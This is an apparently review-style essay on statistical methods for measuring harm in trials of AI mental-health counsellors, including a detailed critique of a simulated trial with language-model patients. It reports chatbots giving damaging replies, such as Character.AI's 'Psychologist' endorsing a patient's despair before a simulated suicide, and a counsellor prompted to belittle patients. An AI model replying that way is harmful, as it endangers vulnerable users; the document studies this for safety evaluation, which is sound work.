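The ordinary odds ratio is (1 × 100) ÷ (99 × 0), which has no finite value. Many programs avoid the division by zero with a continuity correction. They add 0.5 to each of the four cells, which gives (1.5 × 100.5) ÷ (99.5 × 0.5) = 3.0. The size of the correction is arbitrary, and adding 0.1 instead would give an odds ratio of 11.

Peto's method compares the observed number of events in the counsellor group with the number expected if the counsellor made no difference. Here one event occurred and half an event was expected. Dividing the difference, 0.5, by its variance, 0.25, gives a log odds ratio of 2, which is an odds ratio of 7.4 (*e*²). The method assumes that the true effect is small. The 7.4 comes largely from the formula, because when the groups are equal in size and all the events occur in the counsellor group, the method gives a similar odds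 ratio however many events there are. Five events against none would give 7.7.

The risk difference needs no correction for zero events, but its usual confidence interval assumes that the estimates follow a bell curve, which fits poorly when there is only one event. The formula also treats the control group's true risk as known to be exactly zero because no events were observed in that group.

Fisher's exact test takes the total number of events as fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the groups at least as unevenly as observed. A single event must fall in one group or the other, so both possible divisions are equally uneven and *p* is 1. With 100 people per group, five events against none gives *p* = 0.06, and six against none gives 0.03. A trial of this size with five or fewer events in total therefore can't produce a significant result on this test, even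 if the counsellor caused all of them.

The methods disagree because a single event gives very little information about a ratio, so each estimate depends largely on the method's assumptions. The intervals are more useful here. Both odds ratio intervals range from a large reduction in risk to a very large increase.

### Combining several trials

A meta-analysis pools trials to collect more events. It should compare each counsellor group with its own control group before combining the results. Suppose a trial of severely ill people gives 400 of them a counsellor and 100 a workbook, and 2% of each group have a serious event. That is 8 people with the counsellor and 2 with the workbook. A second trial, in people with mild symptoms, has 100 counsellor users, 400 workbook users and no serious events. Adding the raw numbers gives 8 events in 500 people with the counsellor and 2 in 500 with the workbook,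 so the counsellor appears to quadruple the risk even though neither trial found any difference.

The Mantel-Haenszel method avoids this error. For each trial, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of counsellor users with and without an event, *c* and *d* the same numbers for controls, and *N* the total. The pooled odds ratio is

sum of (*a* × *d* ÷ *N*) / sum of (*b* × *c* ÷ *N*)

If one trial has 1 event in one group and 0 in the other, and a second trial has 2 and 1, with 100 people in every group, the pooled odds ratio is (0.5 + 0.99) / (0 + 0.49), or about 3.0. The first trial needs no correction for its zero because the second trial makes the denominator greater than zero. If software adds 0.5 to each of the first trial's cells anyway, the pooled ratio falls to 2.4.

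Software often adds a continuity correction when a cell is zero. Ades, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews*, discuss an investigation of 885 meta-analyses with zero cells. In 64% of them, reviewers had used the Mantel-Haenszel method in RevMan, a program that applies the correction by default. In about 30% of cases, the correction biased the odds ratio by at least 25%. This is a problem for safety reviews because the correction usually makes a harmful treatment look less harmful than it is.

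*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard advice from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care. The advice is based largely on two simulation studies, by Sweeting and colleagues in 2004 and Bradburn and colleagues in 2007. In those studies, Peto's method performed best when fewer than 1% of people had an event, the groups were of similar size and the effect was not very large. Outside those conditions, the best choices were the Mantel-Haenszel method without a correction, logistic regression and an exact method. Deeks and colleagues advise against the inverse-variance method for rare events because it weights each trial by the estimated precision of its result, and that estimate is unreliable when there are few events.

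The choice of method can change the main finding. Hayes, Lewis and Lewis (2019), in *Newer-Generation Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, compared nine analyses of the same data on suicides in antidepressant trials. The odds ratio was 0.72 with the uncorrected Mantel-Haenszel method, 1.74 with Peto's method and 2.93 when they added up the raw numbers. Only the two analyses that pooled raw numbers across trials found a significant increase. Hayes and colleagues consider those two biased, but note that the intervals from all their other analyses include potentially important increases in risk. Researchers should therefore choose a main method before they see the data, then show whether other reasonable methods change the answer.

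Pooling trials doesn't guarantee enough events. According to Cochrane training slides, only 12% of 4,177 meta-analyses of rare events had 80% power to detect a halving of risk.

### Trials with no events in either group

In the Woebot and Limbic trials, no one in either group had a serious adverse event. Statisticians call these double-zero trials, and they are hard to use because two zeros are compatible with any ratio of risks. The documentation for metafor, a meta-analysis program, shows this by plotting how well each possible odds ratio fits a trial's data. For a double-zero trial, this plot, called a likelihood curve, is flat.

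Most ratio analyses leave out trials with no events in either group. This loses little information about the ratio but a great deal about the absolute risk. Suppose ten trials each have 100 people per group. Nine have no events, and the tenth has 3 in the AI counselling group and 1 in the control group. A ratio analysis uses only the tenth trial and gives an odds ratio of 3.1. In that trial, the risk is 2 percentage points higher with AI counselling. Across all ten trials, it is only 0.2 points higher, at 3 in 1,000 compared with 1 in 1,000. A reader who sees the ratio without the absolute risks could think the danger is much greater than it is.

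A continuity correction lets a ratio analysis include double-zero trials, those with no events in either group, but it can produce an apparent effect where none was observed. The Limbic analysis included 322 app users and 209 workbook users, with no serious events in either group. Adding 0.5 to each cell gives an odds ratio of 0.65, which favours the app only because its group was larger. Sweeting and colleagues proposed corrections that depend on the size of the opposite group, and these would give a ratio of exactly 1. Adding double-zero trials with this kind of correction can still change a pooled result. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* describes a set of heparin trials in which a statistically significant benefit disappeared when researchers did this.

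Trials with no events in either group can be included in a pooled risk difference without correction, because each has a difference of zero. Bradburn and colleagues found that the resulting confidence intervals are too wide when events are rare, so the analysis often misses real harm. *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses* points out that the risk difference also depends on how long the trials lasted. If an AI counsellor doubles a constant weekly risk, the risk ratio stays near 2 in short and long trials, while the risk difference grows every week.

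Mixed logistic models estimate the odds of an event in each trial and allow those odds to vary between trials. A double-zero trial, which has no events in either group, helps to estimate the distribution of control risks if the model assumes that all trials share one, but adds no information about the odds ratio if the model gives every trial its own separate control risk. In the simulations for *Laplace approximation, penalized quasi-likelihood, and adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature*, these models gave poor estimates when either group had too few events. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*, found that they work best with many trials and that corrections can do better when there are only a few.

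A beta-binomial model assumes that the true risks in different trials follow a beta distribution, so a group with no events counts as evidence that its risk was low. The standard version estimates the control groups' risk across all trials and links it to the risk in the treated groups. This ignores which control group belongs to which treated group, the same weakness that made the counsellor appear to quadruple the risk. Mathes, Schulz and Kuss (2026), in *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization*, tested a version that keeps each trial's groups together. In simulations based on real reviews, the two versions usually gave similar results. The standard one had trouble when trials differed greatly in size, but tended to do better when effects varied a lot between trials. In a set of 60 heart surgery trials, an inverse-variance analysis dropped 35 that had no events in either group, while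 both beta-binomial versions could use them.

No statistical model can correct for a failure to monitor adverse events. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that few studies of generative AI counsellors formally monitored them, so when a report mentions no serious events, a reviewer often can't tell whether none occurred or nobody checked. Entering such studies as double-zero trials would treat missing data as zero events and make the pooled risk look lower.

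### When one person has several events

The methods so far count people with at least one event. One person can have several crises, though, and 84% of the drug trials in *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* gave no information on repeated events. A Poisson model uses all of them:

log(expected events) = *a* + *b* × group + log(person-weeks)

Here, group is 1 for the counsellor and 0 for the control, and *e* to the power *b* is the ratio of the two event rates. The last term, called the offset, adjusts for unequal exposure. If the control group has 20 crises in 800 person-weeks and the counsellor group has 20 in 400, the rate ratio is 2.

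The Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. This assumption fails when a few people account for most of the events, a pattern called overdispersion. Suppose each group has 100 people who all stay for eight weeks, and 20 people in each group have a crisis. Those in the control group have one each, for a total of 20 crises, while in the counsellor group 19 people have one and the other has 21, for a total of 40. The Poisson model gives a rate ratio of 2.0, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.4, which makes the counsellor look clearly dangerous. But the variance in the counsellor group is 4.5, about eleven times the mean of 0.4. An interval based on the actual spread between people runs from 0.7 to 6.1.

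A negative binomial model allows for overdispersion by setting the variance to the mean plus *k* times the mean squared, with *k* estimated from the data. This usually gives confidence intervals that better reflect the uncertainty. The model can't show whether the counsellor destabilised the person with 21 crises or whether that person was already unstable and was assigned to the counsellor by chance. Researchers should report the number of people with a crisis alongside the number of crises, and look closely at that person's case.

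Zárate, Velasco-Téllez and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and preliminary efficacy of Aurora*, used a negative binomial model, which suited the data, to study adverse events with a Mexican therapy app that is not a chatbot. They compared 24 people who had the app and medication with 10 who had medication alone, without randomising them. The rate ratio for adverse events was 0.69 (*p* = 0.71), and the odds ratio for having any event was 1.24, with an interval from 0.09 to 10.87. They call the incidence "comparable", but the sample was so small that the interval is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

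### Combining different harms

Researchers can also get more events by combining several kinds of harm into one composite endpoint, such as "suicide attempt, psychiatric admission or emergency visit". If each of three harms affects 0.3% of controls and 0.6% of people using the AI counsellor, a trial needs about 7,800 people per group to detect the difference in any one of them. If nobody has more than one of these harms, the composite affects 0.9% of controls and 1.8% of users, and the trial needs only about 2,600 people per group.

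The gain from combining outcomes depends on the counsellor affecting all of them in the same direction. Suppose researchers combine just one of those harms with a mild complaint that affects 10% of both groups. The composite then rises only from 10.3% to 10.6%, and they need about 163,000 people per group, because the mild complaint adds noise but no information about harm.

The self-harm trial shows a milder form of this. The main outcome had a hazard ratio of 1.29 for online training (interval 1.02 to 1.64). A broader outcome, which added some injuries and poisonings that clinicians had not originally recorded as self-harm, had a smaller ratio of 1.17. Its interval was narrower (0.97 to 1.41), but the result was not significant. Self-harm that led to hospital or death had a ratio of 1.34, but there were fewer cases and the interval was wider (0.94 to 1.91). All three ratios are above 1,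 which suggests harm, but the researchers would have reported no significant increase if they had chosen either of the other definitions as their main outcome.

In a composite outcome, a common mild event can also completely hide a rare serious one. In a trial with 1,000 people per group, suppose 6 counsellor users and 2 controls attempt suicide, while 200 counsellor users and 220 controls report a week of low mood. If nobody has both events, the composite is 206 against 222, and the counsellor looks slightly safer. Readers need to see the difference in attempts even though it is not significant on its own (*p* is about 0.29). They often can't. In the drug trial review, for example, 26% of the reports selected which adverse events to print by how common they were.

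### How much extra harm is acceptable?

Researchers can use a non-inferiority test to support a claim that a counsellor is about as safe as a control. Before the trial, they set a margin, the largest increase in risk they would accept. They claim non-inferiority only if the whole 95% interval for the difference in risk lies below that margin, so a small trial with a wide interval fails the test.

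McFadyen and colleagues planned a non-inferiority trial but analysed it as a superiority trial, which looks for a difference between groups. The upper end of the simple interval for the difference in adverse events of any kind was about 7 percentage points, so the app would have passed with a non-inferiority margin of 10 points but failed with a margin of 5. Calling two groups "equivalent" is therefore unclear unless researchers state the margin.

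For grave harms, a non-inferiority margin that looks strict can be very lenient. If 0.1% of controls attempt suicide, a margin of one percentage point would allow the counsellor to raise the risk elevenfold. A margin of 0.1 points would rule out a doubling, but the trial would need about 15,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority if the true risks are equal. Non-inferiority is easier to test where harm is common. *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Non-Suicidal Self-Injury* describes a trial in 240 adults with borderline personality disorder, many of whom injure themselves repeatedly. The trial found that six months of therapy was non-inferior to twelve for the frequency of self-injury.

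Careless measurement makes it easier for a company to show in a non-inferiority trial that its product is safe. If the true risks are 3.5% with the counsellor and 2% without, and researchers miss half of the events in both groups, the expected difference shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to 0.75. The same error would make it harder to show in a superiority trial that the product works.

### Testing many harms at once

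A trial may record dozens of different harms. If researchers run 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The chance is lower when events are very rare, because Fisher's test often can't produce a significant result from so few events. Among the review's 84 drug trials that tested for differences in harm, only 3 adjusted for the number of tests.

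The simplest correction for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the limit falls to 0.25%, and a trial with 100 people per group would need at least ten events in one group and none in the other to reach it. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* warns that such corrections tend to miss true signals. A strict limit protects patients from useless treatments in a trial of benefit, but it can hide a product's harms in a safety analysis.

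The self-harm trial compared two programmes with usual care and reported 97.5% confidence intervals, which correspond to a significance threshold of 2.5% for each comparison. The result for online training implies a *p*-value of about 1.6%, so the excess of self-harm was significant. With four comparisons, the threshold would have been 1.25%, and the same excess would not have been significant.

A reasonable compromise is to name one or two grave harms before the trial, correct for multiple testing across those alone, and treat all other harms as exploratory. For the exploratory harms, researchers can report the counts and intervals for each group without labelling differences as "significant" or "not significant". If they find an unexpected cluster, such as four users who stopped taking their medication after talking to the counsellor, they can read those users' transcripts and check for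 the same pattern in the next trial.

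## What did one simulated trial show about these measures?

In February 2026, Steenstra and colleagues published a simulated trial that measured harm, crises, dropout and adherence together. Language models played patients with alcohol use disorder, each of whom was due to have four weekly sessions. The researchers compared six conditions:

- plain ChatGPT (a GPT-5 model), with no instructions except on the length of its messages
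- ChatGPT with a therapy prompt, which covered motivational interviewing and a crisis protocol
- Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same therapy prompt
- the "Psychologist" character on Character.AI, which had already had over 91 million conversations with users
- a deliberately harmful counsellor, a Gemini model with instructions to show no empathy and to tell patients that they would never change
- a government booklet about drinking, which the simulated patients read in instalments

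Companies have since released successors to the models tested, so the results don't reliably show which chatbot is safest now. They are more useful for showing how the choice of measure changes which chatbot appears safest.

### How the software generated patients and their weeks

Steenstra and colleagues wrote 15 patient profiles. They took five types of alcohol dependence from a survey of 1,484 people and wrote three versions of each, in which the patient had no intention of changing, was considering it, or was already trying. They ran the more common types more often, for a total of 30 patients per condition. Because these were repeated runs of 15 profiles, they varied less than 30 separate people would.

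Gemini 2.5 Pro played every patient. Before each reply, it interpreted the counsellor's message in light of the patient's beliefs, updated ten scores such as hopelessness and craving, wrote down why they had changed, and chose a way of coping. In one example, a patient decides that the counsellor has ignored his struggle, his hopelessness rises from 4 to 5, and he replies, "Easier said than done..."

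After each session, a language model wrote a diary of the patient's following week and updated the scores again. It also chose which of ten adverse outcomes had happened, from shame or neglected duties to relapse, dropout and suicide. Patients who dropped out or died had no more sessions.

The model had to select plausible events. It received the patient's profile, scores, transcripts and earlier events, but Steenstra and colleagues don't mention giving it any figures on how often such events happen to real people. A plausible event can still be rare. For example, a suicide after a cruel session is believable, but most people who have one do not kill themselves.

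In the first of the team's two checks on the simulated patients, the patients filled in standard questionnaires. For the ten psychological measures, the correlations between their answers and their assigned scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.98. This shows that the model could play a part consistently, but because it had read the assigned scores before it answered, the result doesn't show that people with those scores would behave in the same way.

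Second, six professionals and three graduate students each read three or four cases and rated them out of 5. The average scores were 3.77 for realism, 3.47 for whether the patient could pass for a real one, and 4.27 for whether the diary and adverse outcomes made clinical sense. One rater called a suicide attempt after a harmful session "very realistic". Some were less impressed by the dialogue, which one compared to "a dramatic Disney movie". Because the raters judged only whether individual stories were believable, their scores don't show whether the right number of patients relapsed or died.

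### Why the harmful counsellor recorded fewer crises

Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because patients dropped out or died. The appendix gives first-session results as natural logarithms of each counsellor's ratio to the harmful counsellor. For example, plain ChatGPT's figure for dropout is −0.57, which converts to a ratio of *e*^−0.57 ≈ 0.57, or 17 to 30. Only one set of whole-number counts fits all the dropout ratios, and the crisis counts can be worked out the same way from the ratios and *p*-values.

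| Condition | Dropouts after session 1 | Self-harm crises in session 1 | Adverse outcomes in week 1, as a share of the harmful counsellor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful counsellor | 30 | 1 | 100% |
| Plain ChatGPT | 17 | 23 | 73% |
| Character.AI | 13 | 12 | 73% |
| Gemini with therapy prompt | 12 | 16 | 74% |
| ChatGPT with therapy prompt | 8 | 14 | 82% |
| Booklet | 2 | 16 | 68% |

All 30 patients left the deliberately harmful counsellor after one session. As intended, it did worst on dropout and adverse outcomes, but it had only one self-harm crisis, compared with 12 to 23 in the other conditions. If a company had used self-harm crises as its only safety endpoint, this counsellor would have ranked safest by a wide margin.

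Steenstra and colleagues think this happened because patients dropped out of therapy before they could express such distress. Dropout would explain a low total over four weeks, but it cannot have lowered these counts, because they come from the first session, which all 30 patients attended.

Something must have differed within the sessions. Patients could end a session early, and one of the clinicians thought it natural to walk out on a therapist who attacks you. Patients who left after a few messages had less time to mention suicide. Patients may also have argued with the counsellor instead of confiding in it. Dividing crises by the number of sessions would not correct for either problem. To adjust for short sessions, researchers would need the number of patient messages. To find distress that patients kept from the counsellor, they would need a measure taken outside the conversation, such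 as the simulated diary.

### A different winner for each endpoint

Steenstra and colleagues left the harmful counsellor out of their main comparison. Over the whole trial, the other five conditions had these totals:

| Condition | All adverse outcomes | Suicides | Crises involving loss of reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ChatGPT | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini with therapy prompt | 262 | 1 | 2 |
| Character.AI | 268 | 4 | 13 |
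| ChatGPT with therapy prompt | 362 | 1 | 12 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

Plain ChatGPT had the fewest adverse outcomes, and the researchers call it the safest model overall, but three of its patients died by suicide. ChatGPT with the therapy prompt had 67% more adverse outcomes but one suicide. Gemini did best on loss of reality and tied for the fewest suicides.

With 30 patients per condition, the suicide counts can't support any ranking of the conditions. Even the largest gap, 4 of 30 against 1 of 30, gives *p* = 0.35 on Fisher's exact test, so chance could easily have produced it. The 95% interval is about 4% to 31% for the first rate and 0.1% to 17% for the second. Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge that the differences were not significant, but still call the higher counts "markedly higher" and say they raise questions about deploying those systems.

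The total of adverse outcomes is large enough for significance tests, but it combines ten outcomes and counts planning to buy alcohol as much as a death. Dropout is one of the ten, though the researchers warn that it is not always a bad sign, since many people with milder alcohol problems attend only one or two sessions however good the care is. Deaths also hold the total down, because a patient who dies after the first session adds nothing in the next three weeks, while one who survives, feels ashamed and argues with his family can add several outcomes every week.

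### Totals that grew because patients stayed

The ranking on total adverse outcomes is nearly the reverse of the ranking on early dropout. Plain ChatGPT had the lowest total, with 17 patients dropping out after the first session, while the booklet had the highest, with two dropping out. Patients who stayed had more simulated weeks in which an adverse outcome could occur.

A Poisson model can correct for this with an offset for exposure, but Steenstra and colleagues do not mention one, and their published results show that they did not use one. For plain ChatGPT against Character.AI, a comparison of raw totals gives

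ln(217 / 268) ÷ √(1/217 + 1/268) = −0.211 ÷ 0.091 = −2.31

which corresponds to *p* = 0.021, exactly the published value. The same sum for Gemini against Character.AI gives 0.794, also as published. Because the two pairs of conditions did not have equal numbers of sessions, an offset would have changed these results.

The paper does not give the number of sessions in each condition, but the dropout figures narrow the range. At most 13 patients using plain ChatGPT came back for a second session, so that condition had between about 41 and 69 sessions, or between 3.1 and 5.3 adverse outcomes per session. The booklet had at most 114 sessions, so its rate was at least 4.3, and either condition could have had the lower rate.

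The first week allows a fairer comparison because every condition still had all its patients. The booklet had the fewest adverse outcomes of all six conditions that week, yet the researchers conclude from the four-week totals that it had the poorest safety profile. ChatGPT with the therapy prompt had 13% more adverse outcomes than plain ChatGPT that week, not 67% more. Judging by the *p*-values in the appendix, the counts were roughly 160 and 140, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

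This undermines one of the paper's main conclusions. Steenstra and colleagues suggest that the therapy prompt made ChatGPT less safe, perhaps because playing a therapist weakened its usual safeguards and created friction with patients. But with the prompt it lost only 8 patients after the first session, compared with 17 without it, which is hard to reconcile with more friction. Much of the extra harm in its total may come from keeping more patients.

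The paper also reports that dropout did not differ significantly between these five conditions. This is compatible with the large differences after the first session if many of the remaining patients left later. A count of dropouts at the end does not show when patients left.

Dropout also makes the trial's positive results harder to interpret. Scores on a recovery questionnaire improved significantly with plain ChatGPT and with Gemini, and declined with the booklet. Patients filled in the questionnaire just before each session, so only those who returned could show any change. With plain ChatGPT, at most 13 of 30 returned, and they may have been the ones who were doing well.

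### Crisis steps without a denominator

Language models detected the crises and scored each counsellor's replies against the four-step protocol. Only two conditions, ChatGPT and Gemini with the therapy prompt, had instructions to follow the protocol. Both assessed the danger significantly more often than Character.AI did. ChatGPT also did so more often with the prompt than without it.

Steenstra and colleagues compared how many times each counsellor took a step, but did not report this as a share of the crises it faced. Doing so might strengthen the finding here, because plain ChatGPT had more occasions to assess danger in the first session, with 23 self-harm crises against 14 for the prompted version. From the first-session figures, Character.AI appears to have taken none of the four steps, although its patients had 12 self-harm crises.

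The other finding, that plain ChatGPT and the two prompted models responded alike once they had identified a crisis, is much weaker. It is based on finding no significant difference in attempts to de-escalate, and the researchers say that all four steps were very rare in the first session. If they stayed rare, a real difference would be hard to detect.

The crisis counts also depend on the detector's accuracy. In a test on 40 Reddit posts, ten of each kind, it recognised every threat to self or others and raised no false alarms on the harmless posts, but it missed three of the ten posts that showed a loss of reality. Steenstra and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency towards false alarms, which they call a desirable bias, but their own table shows the opposite. If the detector did as badly in the trial, the counts of loss-of-reality crises are too low in every condition.

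### When one patient was enough

The researchers tested whether 30 patients per condition were enough by borrowing the idea of saturation from interview studies, which stop once further interviews add nothing new. They drew repeated random samples of 1 to 30 patients from their own results and calculated the width of the 95% interval at each sample size. They then fitted a curve to the widths and estimated the width at which it would flatten out. They counted a measure as saturated once its interval had narrowed by 95% of the possible amount. Every measure met this rule, after about ten patients on average and 23 at most.

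The rule fails for rare events. If none of the 30 patients had an event, every random sample contains only zeros, so the interval has no width and the measure counts as saturated after one patient. Steenstra and colleagues report this minimum of one and explain that it typically arose when an event never occurred. But zero events in one patient is compatible with a true rate of up to 95%. Zero in 30 still leaves an upper bound of 9.5%. If repeated runs of the same character always turned out alike, the 30 patients would amount to only 15, and the bound would be 18%.

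For common outcomes, the interval for an average narrows with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many patients would halve it, and adding more would keep narrowing it towards zero. The fitted curve flattens partly because the data stop at 30, so a saturated measure can still be very imprecise, as the suicide figures are.

The researchers do not present saturation as proof of safety. They write that the simulation cannot rule out rare risks outside the patients they modelled, and shows only that the sample was large enough to minimise the margin of error. Even the claim about the margin of error is too strong for events that never occurred in the simulation.

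### What links simulated harm to harm in people?

Steenstra and colleagues make a reasonable case for testing AI counsellors on simulated patients first, because the tests can expose dangerous replies before any person is at risk. In one set of excerpts, Character.AI's "Psychologist" agreed that a simulated patient's mind was a "torture machine" and told him that his father had seen him as a broken object. The simulation then recorded the patient's suicide. The researchers argue that a company should not release a counsellor that talks like this, however realistic the simulated patient is.

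This is a sound reason to reject a product, but it doesn't show how often a human user would have such a conversation. The simulated patient supplied most of the bleak metaphors, and one clinician described another session as two AIs stuck in a loop. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), which also tests chatbots on simulated users, interprets its findings as a "risk floor", meaning that the simulation reveals some dangerous behaviour but cannot capture the full range of real conversations. It also found that newer chatbots were generally safer.

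The simulated *outcomes* have much less support. Across the five main conditions, 13 of 150 simulated patients (8.7%) died by suicide within four weeks. In the large American trial of outpatients at raised risk of suicide, 3.1% of those under usual care harmed themselves, fatally or not, in 18 months. The two groups had different illnesses, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Four of the 30 simulated patients who only read a government booklet died, which suggests that the software produces far too many suicides whatever the treatment. Patients in the five conditions also averaged 4.7 adverse outcomes per completed session. Comparisons between conditions could still be informative if the software exaggerates harm equally in all of them, but nobody has shown that it does.

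Research on other simulated patients gives reasons to doubt it. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models, including the Gemini 2.5 Pro model that played these patients, with people who had the same total scores on psychiatric questionnaires. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the people did, and on most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. They also tended to overstate their illness. When the researchers told models that they were mildly depressed, the median depression score was 12, although the mild range ends at 9. More detailed profiles reduced the sameness but did not remove it. If simulated patients are too alike, a trial may fail to detect a counsellor that is dangerous only for unusual people.

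Simulated patients may also recover too easily. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depressed patients with human conversations. More than 40% of the humans were still describing their problems in a stuck, repetitive way throughout the first 16 messages, while the simulated patients began to move on by about the third. The human conversations were an imperfect standard because they were crowd-sourced or acted, and neither of the two simulators tested was the one used in the alcohol trial. Still, a simulated patient who responds too readily to anything the counsellor says could exaggerate both the benefits and the harms of the counselling. Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that AI counsellors may persuade simulated patients more easily than people because the counsellors and simulated patients run on similar models.

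*VERA-MH* (2026), a project that tests chatbots on simulated users, warns against relying on clinicians' ratings because it is unclear what clinicians should compare the simulated conversations with. They know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

The most encouraging evidence concerns counsellors' skills. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on simulated patients to conduct a first psychiatric interview. Psychiatrists then played patients with both the trained model and the original, and other psychiatrists rated the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. The trained model scored higher in 46 of 60 pairs. Improvement in simulation therefore carried over to conversations with humans, at least in interviewing. But the researchers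 used psychiatrists to avoid exposing patients to an untested system, so the study could not test whether simulated harm predicts real harm.

Steenstra and colleagues say that no study has shown that assessments with actors playing patients can predict harm from treatment, and they offer no such evidence for simulated patients either. They also note that their trial covered only one illness and one style of therapy, used only text, and ran for four sessions, which may be too few for trust to erode. They conclude that their method can identify dangerous behaviour before a human trial but is not enough to prove that a counsellor is safe for people.

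Researchers could test the link directly by simulating a completed trial with human participants, without giving the software the trial's results, and comparing the simulated rates of dropout, deterioration and adverse events in each group with the real ones. The Limbic trial would be a good candidate because its workbook users improved about as much as its app users, whereas the simulated patients who read a booklet got worse. This contrast doesn't refute the simulation, because the illnesses and materials were different, but a simulator that made workbook users deteriorate in a rerun of the Limbic trial would clearly fail the test.

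## Which endpoints should a trial choose?

A hypothetical trial randomly assigns 100 people to use a chatbot and 100 to use a workbook for eight weeks. The researchers could judge safety by any of three endpoints.

| Endpoint | Chatbot | Workbook | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse events, among everyone assigned | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Equally safe |
| Deterioration, among people who completed the final assessment | 7 of 80 (8.8%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | Chatbot slightly safer |
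| Deterioration or dropout, among everyone assigned | 27 of 100 | 19 of 100 | Chatbot more harmful |

All three endpoints are defensible. Serious events matter most to patients. Deterioration among completers includes only people whose symptoms the researchers measured, so it leaves out the 20 chatbot users and 10 workbook users who missed the final assessment. The third endpoint keeps all 200 people and counts those 30 as harmed, since some may have left because they felt worse. The last two endpoints disagree only because they treat these 30 people differently.

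None of the verdicts is conclusive. With no serious events in 100 people, the upper 95% bound on the risk is still 3%. The interval for the difference in deterioration among completers runs from about 10 percentage points lower with the chatbot to 7 points higher, and the interval for the combined endpoint runs from about 4 points lower to 20 points higher. But if endpoints were chosen after seeing these results, a company could truthfully publish just the first two rows and a critic just the third.

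Researchers can prevent this by registering their main endpoint before they see any data, in enough detail that another team would arrive at the same count. "Adverse events" is too vague, because it leaves open whom to include in the denominator and how to count people who dropped out. In the 23 digital trials covered by *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, only eight protocols defined an adverse event. In one other trial, the definition, deterioration on the main outcome, first appeared in the results paper, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers had intended it from the start.

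For the invented trial, a better main endpoint would be deterioration among everyone assigned, including people who had stopped using the product. Staff would try hard to reach the 30 who left. If they reached all 30 and found that 6 of the 20 chatbot users and 1 of the 10 workbook users had got worse, the totals would be 13 in the chatbot group and 10 in the workbook group.

### A practical set of endpoints

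A trial needs several endpoints, with one or two named as primary, because no single endpoint can cover every kind of harm. The set below suits trials that compare a chatbot with an active control such as a workbook.

| Endpoint | Definition | Denominator | Timing | Method in both groups | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse events | Death, danger to life, disability or hospital care, from any cause | Everyone assigned | From assignment until a month after access ends | Same questions, plus health records | Usually too rare to compare |
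| Solicited negative effects | Unwanted effects reported in answer to set questions | Everyone assigned, with the number who answered | Every two weeks | Same questionnaire, outside the app | People may not recognise a harm |
| Deterioration | Worsening beyond measurement error, with a separate rule for suicidal thoughts | Everyone assigned | Every two weeks and at follow-up | Same symptom scale | Misses people who start near the top of the scale |
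| Confirmed crises | Imminent danger or loss of touch with reality, confirmed by a clinician | Everyone assigned, and person-weeks | Throughout | Same screening questions and clinician calls, with crises found in transcripts listed separately | Clinicians cannot reach everyone |
| Response to crises | Share of protocol steps completed within a set number of replies | Confirmed crises in conversation | At each crisis | Transcripts for the chatbot, staff records for any human contact | A workbook has no replies to score |
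| Treatment discontinuation | Stopping before the planned end, by reason | Everyone who started | Date of last use | Usage records and a short exit call | People who feel worst may give no reason |
| Study attrition | Missing an assessment | Everyone assigned | At each assessment | Same reminders and payments | Does not show what happened to the missing |
| Dependence | Failed attempts to stop, or use that damages sleep, work or friendships | Everyone who started | Start, end and a month after access ends | Same questions about sleep, work and social contact | Questions about craving suit only the chatbot |
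| Fidelity | Score on a therapy scale chosen beforehand | Random sample of sessions | Throughout, and after each update | Blind raters for sessions, a check of completed exercises for the workbook | Does not measure safety |

Some of this can take little effort in a digital trial. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events* recommends putting a link for reporting problems on the website or in emails, and flagging participants automatically when a score passes a set limit. Both groups would need the same link and limit.

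Trials can harm people who are not counted in any denominator in the table. One trial in that review used an automatic check that turned away people with more severe depression, which contributed to "disappointment, frustration and a sense of exclusion". Those people were never assigned to a group, so researchers would have to follow them separately.

### How the purpose changes the choice

A feasibility study is too small to compare rates of harm, but it can test whether the team would notice harm. Its main endpoints could be the share of participants whose condition is known at the end of the study, the time from an alert to contact with a clinician, and the share of dropouts who give a reason for leaving. If the team loses track of a fifth of its participants, it should improve its follow-up before recruiting hundreds more.

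Identical methods matter most in an efficacy trial, because it compares rates in the two groups. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, advised including people with several disorders in later trials, because they reflect the people who would use the product. Her advice appears in *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the minutes of a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meeting on generative mental health devices in November 2025.

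Researchers who compare AI counselling with human therapists need a non-inferiority margin and one fidelity scale for both groups. They should count harm from the day of assignment, because waiting is part of the care. If the human therapy has a three-week waiting list, a suicide attempt in the second week belongs to that group's total. Because a chatbot stores every word and a therapist's notes may omit a passing remark about suicide, the researchers should also record the human sessions or rely on questionnaires that both groups answer.

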